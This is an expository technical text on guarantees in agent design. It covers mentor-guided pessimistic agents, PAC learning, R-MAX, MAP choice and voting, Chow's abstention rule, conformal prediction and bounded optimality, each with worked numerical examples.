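If exploration is dangerous, an agent can leave it to someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its next action. The mentor might be a human expert or an existing program that engineers trust. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices, much as Inq explores. When it chooses its own actions, it maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero.

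In their test, each cell of a 10 × 10 grid had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a large penalty at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. Mentee left about 7 per cent of its steps to the mentor. The other agents explored until they fell into traps.

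Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its other actions have no safety guarantee. It might wrongly conclude from its observations that an untested shortcut is safe, and take it to get the reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed an agent that also guards against this error.

The pessimistic agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose the delivery robot has three models, with probabilities of 90, 6 and 4 per cent. An untested door leads to a shortcut worth 0.9 in the first and third models but to ruin, worth 0, in the second. The familiar corridor is worth 0.5 in all of them. The door's expected value is about 0.85, so an ordinary agent would go through it. With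 β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models. The door's worst case is 0 and the corridor's is 0.5, so the robot takes the corridor. With β = 0.8, it would keep only the first model and choose the door.

Such an agent would learn little alone, so it too has a mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value of the mentor's policy if both models were true. It asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also does so if every policy has a worst-case value of zero for the agent. In the example, the robot might draw its first model of the world and a model of the mentor as someone who uses the door. The difference between the two values is then 0.4, and if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot has a 20 per cent chance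 of asking the mentor to act.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its requests become vanishingly rare. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened before. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its life, unless the mentor chooses the action. Here w is the initial probability of the true model of the world. The constant c is the relative weight of a copy of that model in which all rewards stop forever once E happens. Until E happens, the copy predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no evidence counts against it. If β is close enough to 1, the copy always stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic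 priors used an environment of the same kind to lock an agent into a bad policy.

The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions, which can cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. If the mentor never causes a certain kind of catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. However, the theorem requires that a program can recognise the event within the time and memory limits that define the agent's set of models.

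### What the pessimistic agent gives up

The agent is guaranteed only to perform as well as its mentor. If the mentor always takes the slow corridor, the robot may do so forever, even though the door was safe. The agent can outperform the mentor when doing so involves nothing that looks dangerous. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But the theorem covers all unprecedented events, so the agent is also discouraged from making a useful discovery or attempting a rescue that nobody has tried before.

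The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose w is 2^−100 and c is 2^−20. To keep the chance of causing E below 1 per cent, β must be within about 10^−38 of 1, so the agent has to take seriously almost every model it can represent. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can first watch the mentor for a long time, which should make the true model much more probable. If w rises to 0.5 and c is one in a thousand, β = 0.999995 is enough. Under a prior that favours simple models, c is smaller for events that take longer to describe, so preventing complicated disasters may require a higher β than preventing simple ones.

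The mentor has to be trustworthy, because the theorem places no limits on what the mentor causes. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once a mentor has driven the robot off the loading dock, the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing the same.

Cohen and Hutter also can't say how many steps the agent needs to match its mentor, or how many times it will ask for help. The calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models, and a practical approximation would need its own proof. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003, in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their parameter β is meant to make the degree of pessimism adjustable.

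In 2020, Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee for general environments that was stronger than matching a mentor and did not lead to destruction or incapacitation. Stronger guarantees are possible in simpler settings. Vanessa Kosoy studied environments with finitely many, fully visible states and a mentor who always has some chance of choosing the best action. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there, and its total regret stays finite. The rule would not help a robot in a changing building, because the robot may never encounter exactly the same state twice.

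## Most-probably-correct designs: bounded error, best guesses and their costs

Exact search can take too long, and most convergence proofs don't limit how long a learning agent may take to start acting well. A designer who needs an answer now can instead accept some chance of error, with or without a proven limit on that chance.

### Monte Carlo and Las Vegas algorithms

Some algorithms draw random numbers as they run. A Monte Carlo algorithm finishes within a fixed time but may return a wrong answer, though its designer can usually prove that the probability of error is small. A Las Vegas algorithm never returns a wrong answer, but its running time depends on the random numbers it draws.

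Freivalds' algorithm is a simple Monte Carlo method for checking whether two tables of numbers were multiplied correctly. Suppose a company pays a supplier to multiply two large square tables, A and B, and receives the result C. The algorithm can check C without repeating the multiplication. It draws a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying A by B in the ordinary way.

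If C is correct, the two results always match. If C is wrong, the table AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, in some column j. In the comparison, the total for d's row includes d when the j-th entry of r is 1 and leaves it out when that entry is 0. Whatever the other entries of r are, the total can be zero in at most one of these two cases. A wrong C therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 checks with independent random columns is below one in a million.

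As with random restarts, the probability comes only from the algorithm's own draws, so the bound holds for every possible A, B and C.

A program that can check a Monte Carlo algorithm's answers can turn it into a Las Vegas algorithm by rerunning it until an answer passes. Stopping a Las Vegas algorithm at a time limit turns it into a Monte Carlo one. If the Las Vegas algorithm takes 1 second on average, at most 1 per cent of its runs can last longer than 100 seconds, since otherwise those runs alone would push the average above 1 second. With a 100-second limit, it therefore fails to answer at most 1 per cent of the time.

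### PAC learning

A program that learns from examples can also go wrong because the examples were unrepresentative. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined reliable learning despite this risk. The learner receives random examples from a probability distribution it doesn't know. A class of rules is learnable if one algorithm works for every rule in the class and every distribution. The algorithm must run in polynomial time and, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, find a rule that misses at most 1/h of the cases it should recognise. The user chooses h, and a larger h means a stricter standard.

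The learned rule in Valiant's definition never accepts a case it should reject. He allows errors in both directions in other settings, and notes that two separate numbers would be more precise than a single h. The usual modern version allows errors in both directions and uses two numbers, ε for the error rate and δ for the probability that learning fails.

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S types. The goal is to draw a sample that misses only types that together make up at most 1 per cent of the urn. He proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough. With ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws for a success probability above 99 per cent, however common or rare each type is. A successful sample may still miss some types, but a later draw is unlikely to produce one of them.

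The same reasoning gives a simple formula when the number of possible rules is finite. Suppose a depot wants to predict which parcels will jam its sorting belt. Its engineers consider rules of the form "a parcel jams if it is longer than L or heavier than W", with 40 values for L and 25 for W. That makes 1,000 rules, and we assume one of them is perfect. A program examines m randomly chosen parcels and picks any rule that fits them all.

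The perfect rule always fits, but a bad rule might fit too. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. It gets each parcel right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that at least one bad rule fits all the examples is at most |H| times as large. To keep this chance at or below δ, the engineers need

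|H| e^(−εm) ≤ δ, and therefore m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 1,000 rules, an error of 5 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent, this gives (6.91 + 4.61)/0.05 ≈ 230.3, so 231 parcels are enough.

The 99 per cent is the chance that the sample leads to a good rule, and it applies once, when the engineers draw the sample. A good rule fails on at most 5 per cent of later parcels. For the remaining 1 per cent of samples, the error rate may be much higher than 5 per cent, and the program cannot detect this because its rule fits every example in the sample.

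Adding rules requires few extra examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. A million rules would need 369 examples. Improving accuracy requires more, since halving the error rate doubles the number of examples. This matters for an agent that uses its rule repeatedly. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance of handling 100 parcels without a mistake is only about 0.6 per cent. To keep the chance of any mistake over 1,000 parcels below 1 per cent, the error rate must be about 1 in 100,000, and learning a rule that accurate takes more than a million examples.

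The class may contain no perfect rule. The program can then pick the rule with the fewest errors in the sample, but the engineers need to know that every rule's sample error is close to its true error. Hoeffding's inequality shows that m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough. With the same figures as before, 2,442 examples ensure, with 99 per cent confidence, that every measured error rate is within 5 percentage points of the true one. The chosen rule is then at most 10 points worse than the best rule in the class, though that rule may itself be poor.

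If L can be any length, there are infinitely many rules and neither formula applies. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that the essential condition for learning a class of rules under every distribution is a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "jams if longer than L" can label a single parcel either way. Given two parcels of different lengths, no such rule marks the shorter one as a jam and the longer one as safe, so the dimension is 1.

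Having enough examples doesn't mean that a program can find the rule in a reasonable time. Suppose the rule is a cipher that is easy to compute once you know its secret key of 1,000 bits. There are 2^1000 possible keys, yet by the formula about 14,000 examples would be enough. Valiant points out that if the cipher is secure, no feasible program can even approximate the encoding rule from examples, including examples it chooses itself.

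### R-MAX and agents that learn by acting

Unlike Valiant's learner, which receives its examples from nature, an agent has to collect its own, and its mistakes during learning have consequences. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) uses a definition from Sham Kakade's 2003 work that counts those mistakes. A step is a mistake if the value of the agent's current policy falls more than ε below that of the best policy from the same state. An agent is PAC-MDP (MDP stands for Markov decision process) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes over its whole life is below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

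Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced R-MAX, the best-known method of this kind. The agent must be able to recognise every state and must know the highest possible reward. It starts with a deliberately over-optimistic model, in which every untested action leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest reward forever. The agent computes the best plan in this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the imaginary result with the outcome frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

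Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step in a corridor it knows well and has never opened a certain door. If the highest possible reward is 1, its model predicts 1 per step behind the door, so the robot goes through. If it finds only 0.2 per step there, it will eventually correct the model and return to the corridor.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the robot's plan is very likely to stay among actions it has tested thoroughly. The robot's model is accurate for those actions and overrates all others, so the plan must be nearly optimal. In the second, the plan has a reasonable chance of reaching an action the robot hasn't tested thoroughly, and the robot learns something from it. There are only finitely many actions to learn about, so this learning can't go on forever. The robot never has to decide whether to explore. E3, an earlier algorithm that Kearns and Singh (2002)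 presented in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, makes that decision explicitly. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubt that such a method would extend easily to games, where an opponent could prevent the agent from exploring when it decides to.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. In the original paper, the number of trials needed before an action counts as known grows with the cube of 4NT·Rmax/ε. Here N is the number of states, Rmax is the highest reward, and T is the time a good policy needs for its average reward to settle near its long-run level. With N = 10, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 64 billion trials of every action in every state.

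Later proofs lowered the bounds considerably. The following figures are for a world with 10 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for rough comparison. With this discount, the total reward is at most 10, so ε is 1 per cent of the maximum.

| Method | Bound on the number of mistaken steps | Value for the small world |
|---|---|---|
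| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 4 × 10^13 |
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 × 10^11 |
| MoRMax | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 × 10^9 |
| UCRLγ | K/(ε²(1 − γ)³), where K is the number of possible transitions | 4 × 10^7 |

The bounds for R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning come from Strehl and colleagues. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the bound for MoRMax, a variant of R-MAX. Lattimore and Hutter proved the UCRLγ bound in 2012, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the best known in 2016. The last row assumes that all 400 transitions are possible. A robot that takes one step per second could act badly for about 12,700 years in total without exceeding the R-MAX bound, or for about 15 months without exceeding the UCRLγ bound.

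Strehl and colleagues warn that such worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic for ordinary problems. They also prove that in some environments every algorithm needs at least on the order of SA/ε² steps, which is 4,000 here, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Many of these steps are needed because actions have random results. If an action always has the same result, one trial is enough to learn it. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) shows that in that case a simple version of R-MAX finds an optimal policy within S × A × T steps, where T is the length of an episode. For the small world, this is 400 steps if T is 10.

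A PAC-MDP guarantee limits how many mistakes an agent makes, but not when it makes them or how bad they are. Strehl and colleagues contrast this with Valiant's setting, where the learner makes all its mistakes before anyone uses the result. An agent might perform well for years and then make more of the mistakes it is allowed. An agent that falls into a trap meets the definition from then on, as it does with asymptotic optimality.

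R-MAX is especially prone to this because it treats everything unknown as ideal. If a warehouse robot running R-MAX has never driven off the loading dock, its model predicts the highest possible reward beyond the edge. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that no learner without prior knowledge could be expected to avoid a fatal first choice. They consider their results interesting mainly for ergodic environments, which have no traps. Their argument no longer applies if the robot's owner rules out the dock beforehand.

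### Choosing the most probable answer

Many systems without a proven error bound compute the probability of each answer from prior beliefs and new evidence, and return the most probable one. This is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice.

Suppose the brake warning light comes on in a van. From past repairs, a diagnostic program puts the probability of a faulty sensor at 60 per cent, worn pads at 30 per cent and a fluid leak at 10 per cent. The driver then reports that the brake pedal feels soft. Drivers report this in 10 per cent of cases with a faulty sensor, 25 per cent with worn pads and 90 per cent with a leak. By Bayes' rule, the program multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the report:

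| Cause | Prior × probability of a soft pedal | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.060 | 27% |
| Worn pads | 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 33% |
| Fluid leak | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 | 40% |

MAP returns "fluid leak". If the program's probabilities are correct, no other method of giving a single answer would be right more often, because every other answer is less likely to be right. But the answer is wrong 60 per cent of the time. A user who sees only "fluid leak" can't tell this case from one in which the probability was 99 per cent.

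The answer also depends on how the designer divides the possibilities. If the program listed a leak at each of the four wheels separately, each with a probability of 10 per cent, the top answer would be worn pads, even though the evidence and the probability of a leak somewhere would be the same.

### Majority voting

When a system's answers vary from run to run, its operator can run it several times and take the most common answer. Developers often do this with language models. Whether this helps depends on how often a single run is right.

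Suppose each run is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and there is only one possible wrong answer. Three votes give the right answer if all three runs are right or exactly two are:

(2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27, or 74 per cent

If each run is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 35 per cent, and more votes widen the difference.

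| Number of runs | Each run right 2/3 of the time | Each run right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 3 | 74% | 35% |
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 11 | 88% | 25% |

Voting makes the system more likely to return its most common answer. That answer can be right even if most runs are wrong, as long as the wrong runs disagree with one another. If the right answer comes up 40 per cent of the time and six wrong ones come up 10 per cent each, three votes with ties broken at random give the right answer 47 per cent of the time, and with enough votes it almost always wins.

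If a Monte Carlo algorithm has a proven minimum success rate above one half on every input, taking a majority vote over independent runs can make it highly reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, if each run is right 2/3 of the time, the majority of 83 runs will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But a success rate measured by tests is usually an average over many questions, so voting may not improve it. For example, a system that is always right on two thirds of the questions and always wrong on the rest would score 67 per cent however many votes are taken.

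### The drug case

Even if a system could reliably identify the most probable answer, acting on it might be a bad choice. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who has to treat a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to bring relief but won't cure him completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and the doctor can't tell which is which.

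The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats B and C as equally likely to be the cure. To see what a most-probably-correct design would do, suppose instead that evidence slightly favours B, giving it a 51 per cent chance of being the cure. Let a complete cure be worth 100, the partial relief that drug A is certain to bring 90, and John's death −1,000.

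| Drug | If B is the cure (51%) | If C is the cure (49%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −439 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −461 |

A design that picks the drug most likely to be the best chooses B, which has an expected value of 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 1,000 = −439. Jill should prescribe A, even though it has no chance of being the best drug, because one of B and C would cure John completely.

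The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to reject the principle that people should do whatever is most likely to be the right thing in light of all the facts. Even a weaker principle fails, because Jill is certain that someone who knew all the facts would not prescribe A, but she would be wrong to conclude that she shouldn't prescribe it.

Only very strong evidence would change the decision. If q is the probability that B kills John, B is the better choice only if 100(1 − q) − 1,000q is more than 90, which requires q to be below about 0.9 per cent. Jill should therefore prescribe A even if a diagnostic program that is right 95 per cent of the time recommends B.

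### Weighting by stakes

The direct remedy is to maximise expected utility, so that stakes count as well as probabilities. MAP is a special case in which all right answers are equally good and all wrong ones equally bad. To weigh the stakes, the agent needs reliable probabilities, a complete enough list of actions and outcomes, and a numerical value for each outcome.

Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, doubts that anyone can meet these requirements. He argues against the claim that expected utility makes utilitarian ethics practical. A real doctor could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in different doses and combinations, so she has millions of options. Each option has a huge number of possible outcomes, if an outcome means everything that might happen in the world afterwards. She would need a value and a probability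 for each outcome.

His objection is strong against anyone who claims to calculate the full expected utility of a real choice, but weaker against a rough calculation that leads to the same decision under any reasonable numbers. With B at 51 per cent, drug A is the better choice whenever John's death is worth less than about 80 on a scale where a complete cure is worth 100, so nobody has to decide whether death is worth −1,000 or −1,000,000. A designer can test how far the numbers can move before the decision changes, and look for better numbers only where the answer is close.

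The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that expected utility may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses. If a designer gives some disaster a value of minus a trillion, an estimated probability of one in a billion contributes −1,000 to the total, as much as if John were certain to die. Few methods can estimate probabilities that small with any accuracy.

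### Chow's rule for abstaining

A system that isn't sure can decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked out when it should abstain, in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong one a penalty of 1, and abstaining a penalty of d. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it carries an expected penalty of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer if p is at least 1 − d, and otherwise abstain.

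Suppose a wrong diagnosis of the brakes leads to £400 of useless work, while a specialist charges £100 to find the cause. Then d = 100/400 = 0.25, and the program should answer only if it is at least 75 per cent sure. It is 40 per cent sure about the van with the soft pedal, so answering would cost £240 on average, and the owner should pay the specialist.

In the drug case, prescribing A corresponds to abstaining. A is 10 worse than a complete cure and death is 1,100 worse, so d is about 0.009. Jill should therefore prescribe B or C only if she is more than 99.1 per cent sure that the drug she chooses is the cure, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

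Chow's rule assumes that all errors cost the same, that abstaining has a known cost, and that the probabilities are right. Trained systems often report wrong probabilities. If the program is right only 60 per cent of the time when it reports a probability of 80 per cent, it will answer at an average cost of £160 when the specialist would have cost £100. Its owner can detect this by comparing reported probabilities with confirmed faults. The rule also assumes that abstaining is possible, but a driver who sees the warning light on a steep descent can't put off deciding whether to brake.

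### Conformal prediction

A system can also return a set of answers instead of one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the 1990s, is a way to choose this set so that it contains the right answer with a guaranteed probability.

Suppose the garage has records of 99 vans with confirmed faults, none of which the engineers used to build the diagnostic program. It runs the program on each van and records a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave the true cause. The garage sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.70. For a new van, it keeps every cause with a score of at most 0.70, meaning a probability of at least 30 per cent. For the soft pedal, this set contains a leak and worn pads but not a faulty sensor.

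If the new van comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true cause. Ties can only raise the chance that the true cause is included. For n records and a permitted error rate α, the garage uses the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

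The proof doesn't require the program's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the sets are larger, and a set that lists every possible fault is correct but useless. The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition.

The 90 per cent is an average over vans and possible collections of records. With 99 records, the true rate for a particular garage typically varies by about 3 percentage points in either direction. Rates for different kinds of vehicle can vary much more. If 90 per cent of the vans are diesel and 10 per cent electric, the sets might contain the true cause for 94 per cent of diesel vans but only 54 per cent of electric ones, and the average would still be 90 per cent.

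An agent with a set of answers still has to choose an action. The set is most useful when one action suits everything in it, as when both a leak and worn pads are reasons to keep the van off the road. The method also doesn't weight answers by their stakes. With different evidence, a leak might have a probability of 5 per cent and drop out of the set, although it is the most dangerous possibility on the list.

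### Changed conditions, correlated errors and adversaries

Suppose light parcels jam the depot's belt above 90 cm, but the learned rule puts the limit at 100 cm because no parcel in the sample had a length in between. If 2 per cent of all parcels are light and between 90 and 100 cm long, the rule is wrong on 2 per cent of parcels, well within its 5 per cent bound. Then a toy shop starts sending light boxes 95 cm long, and the rule's error rises to 30 per cent. The proof was correct, but its bound does not cover the new mix of parcels, because Valiant's definition measures error under the same distribution that supplied the examples.

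If no kind of parcel becomes more than k times as common as before, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of k, which is 15 in this example. The same limit applies to the share of cases that a conformal set misses. To use this limit, the depot has to know k, and it can learn about a new kind of parcel only by continuing to check its predictions.

An agent can cause the change itself. If the depot acts on its rule by charging extra for parcels longer than 100 cm, customers will choose boxes just under that limit. More parcels will then fall in the range where the rule fails.

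Correlated errors weaken bounds that depend on independent trials. If the depot's 231 records describe only 23 different parcels, each entered about ten times, the depot has only 23 independent examples. At 99 per cent confidence, the formula then guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 50 per cent, instead of 5. A programmer who runs Freivalds' algorithm 20 times with the same random column has made only one check, so a wrong table can still pass with a probability of up to 1/2.

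For voting, suppose that each run is right with probability 2/3, but that half the time all runs share a single result instead of being independent. Three votes then give the right answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent if the runs were always independent. Even with an unlimited number of votes, the success rate can't rise above 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1, or 83 per cent. An operator who relies on the table for independent runs may therefore be far too confident, because it suggests that more votes would eventually remove almost all errors.

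An adversary chooses cases deliberately, so a low average error rate is no protection if they can find the errors and repeat them. A competitor who wants to stop the belt and discovers the gap in the rule will send only light boxes 95 cm long, and the rule will fail on every one. Adversaries who can add false examples to the training sample can create a gap without finding an existing one.

The bound for Freivalds' algorithm is much more robust because it holds for every wrong table, including one that a dishonest supplier designs to pass, as long as the supplier can't predict the random column r. A supplier who knows r in advance can alter C without changing Cr, and the false table will pass every time. A company that uses a predictable random-number generator may lose the guarantee without noticing.

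R-MAX also allows for some adversaries. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove their theorem for games in which the opponent's moves affect both the agent's reward and the next state, and the agent aims for the best result it can secure whatever the opponent does. The agent must always recognise the state, and after each round it must see the opponent's move and the rewards. The theorem therefore does not cover an opponent who feeds the robot's camera a false picture or tampers with the reward signal.

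## Judging the program instead of the single choice: bounded optimality

A chess program that would need 10^44 years to find the best move is eventually-optimal. A program that beats grandmasters by looking eight moves ahead and estimating who is winning has no rationality guarantee. Ranking the two by the strength of their guarantees would put the useless program first. This is the most serious objection to the three-way division, which grades choices against an ideal that ignores how much computation they require.

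The statistician Leonard Savage saw the same problem in decision theory in 1967. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he considers a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires her to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point about AIXI. Predicting an environment can take a lot of computing even when its description is short, so a real agent gains by doing the work once and reusing the results, a gain that the AIXI ideal leaves out.

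### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian respond by grading programs instead of choices. In their definition, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, **E**)

Here M is the machine and L_M is the set of all programs it can run. **E** is the set of environments the designer expects, each with a probability. V is the average utility of the results when M runs program l in those environments. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so V already includes any utility lost to computation time.

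For example, a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best average result against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal, although nobody knows which one it is.

A bounded-optimal program can still make bad individual choices. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) compares such a program to the best prediction rule in a limited class, which may be wrong in particular cases but does best on average.

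### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act at once on its best answer for the current one, or the letters will jam. A correct sort is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The machine can also reject a letter immediately, which is worth at least as much as sorting it wrongly.

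The designer has 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent for t = 1, 83 per cent for t = 2 and 99 per cent for t = 5. A program is a list of networks that the machine runs in order.

The best list of networks to run depends on the kind of deadline. If the designer knows the deadline exactly, the best program runs only the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the result's value by c, the best program runs only the network with the highest q − ct, where q is the network's quality and t is its running time in seconds. If the deadline is unpredictable, running several networks one after another may do better than running one.

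The three procedures from the discussion of anytime algorithms show why. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the two faster ones in order gives 0.2 if the deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7, and 0.5 if it falls later. That is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, and no sequence does better.

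With 40 networks, there are far too many lists to compare one by one. Running a worse network after a better one only wastes time, so the designer needs to consider only lists in order of increasing quality. That leaves 2^40 lists, or about a trillion. Storing and reusing partial results, much as Held and Karp's method does for tours, reduces the search to on the order of a million steps.

In the simulation, the best list and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate the list achieved about 7 per cent more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. The list rejected fewer letters because it usually had some answer ready when a letter arrived early. Its performance hardly changed when Russell and Subramanian made the arrival times more irregular, and its lead over the single network grew. A simpler policy, choosing the network that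 would finish in time for half the letters, matched the best single network when letters came very fast but did much worse when they came slowly.

The proof covers only lists of these 40 networks, with known accuracies and a known pattern of arrivals. In practice, a designer would have to learn the accuracies from examples. Russell and Subramanian show that a PAC guarantee for each network carries over to the whole program. If each learned network is within ε of the best network with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the program's value is at most ε + 2ε_q below the optimum. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. If the best list has three networks and each of these bounds has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the result holds with at least 94 per cent probability.

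### Optimal up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality depends on tiny details of the hardware, since saving a few instructions may make a different program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is a constant k such that, for every rival program l′ and every sufficiently large problem size n,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

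V* is the program's value in the worst environment of size n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program would match any rival if it ran on a machine faster by a fixed factor.

Suppose the best route planner needs n² steps for n deliveries. A planner that needs 3n² steps meets the standard, because on a machine three times as fast it would finish just as quickly for any number of deliveries. A planner that needs n³ steps fails because the speedup it requires grows with the number of deliveries, from 1,000 times for 1,000 deliveries to 10,000 times for 10,000.

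Both standards assume that the designer knows how the value of an answer changes with time. A *universal* program is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the time pressure. Russell and Subramanian's doubling construction produces one by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds one after another. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing for the first deadline, the 2-second procedure for each of the next two, and the 7-second procedure for the last. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best list on the original machine reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the universal program is never behind.

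The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If it can detect the deadline when it arrives, as in the mail sorter, it stops then. If each second of delay makes the result less valuable, the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program should act. The constant also matters in practice, since a program that needs a machine a million times as fast meets the definition but is useless without such a machine.

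### The value of one more computation

An agent can also decide for itself how long to think, which is called metareasoning. It treats each computation as an action that takes time and has a possible benefit. Hüllermeier and colleagues explain that the value of a computation is closely related to the value of information, because the computation's result may lead the agent to a better decision.

Suppose a dispatch program is about to send a van by route A, which takes 60 minutes. Route B takes 50 minutes with probability 0.25 and 70 otherwise, so its average is 65. A traffic simulation would settle which it is, but the van has to wait a minute for the result. There is a 25 per cent chance that the simulation will save 10 minutes by changing the choice, so its value is

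0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5 minutes

The program should simulate route B. If route B takes 70 minutes, the program can consider simulating route C, which has a 5 per cent chance of taking 50 minutes and otherwise takes more than 60. That simulation is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 minutes, so the van should leave by route A.

An agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too early. If the simulation of route B were split into two one-minute halves, and the first half revealed nothing without the second, the first half alone would be worth −1 minute. The program would skip it, although the two halves together are worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 minutes. To avoid this, the program would have to evaluate sequences of computations, which takes more time.

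Some working software already does a form of metareasoning. Automated machine-learning tools search for a learning algorithm and settings that suit a data set, and they have to train and test each candidate to evaluate it. One such tool, ML-Plan, reasons about when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that existing tools don't do this in a provably optimal way.

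### The regress

The dispatch program needed the 25 per cent figure to calculate the value of the simulation. If working out that figure takes two minutes, the program loses half a minute overall on average. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that estimate also takes time.

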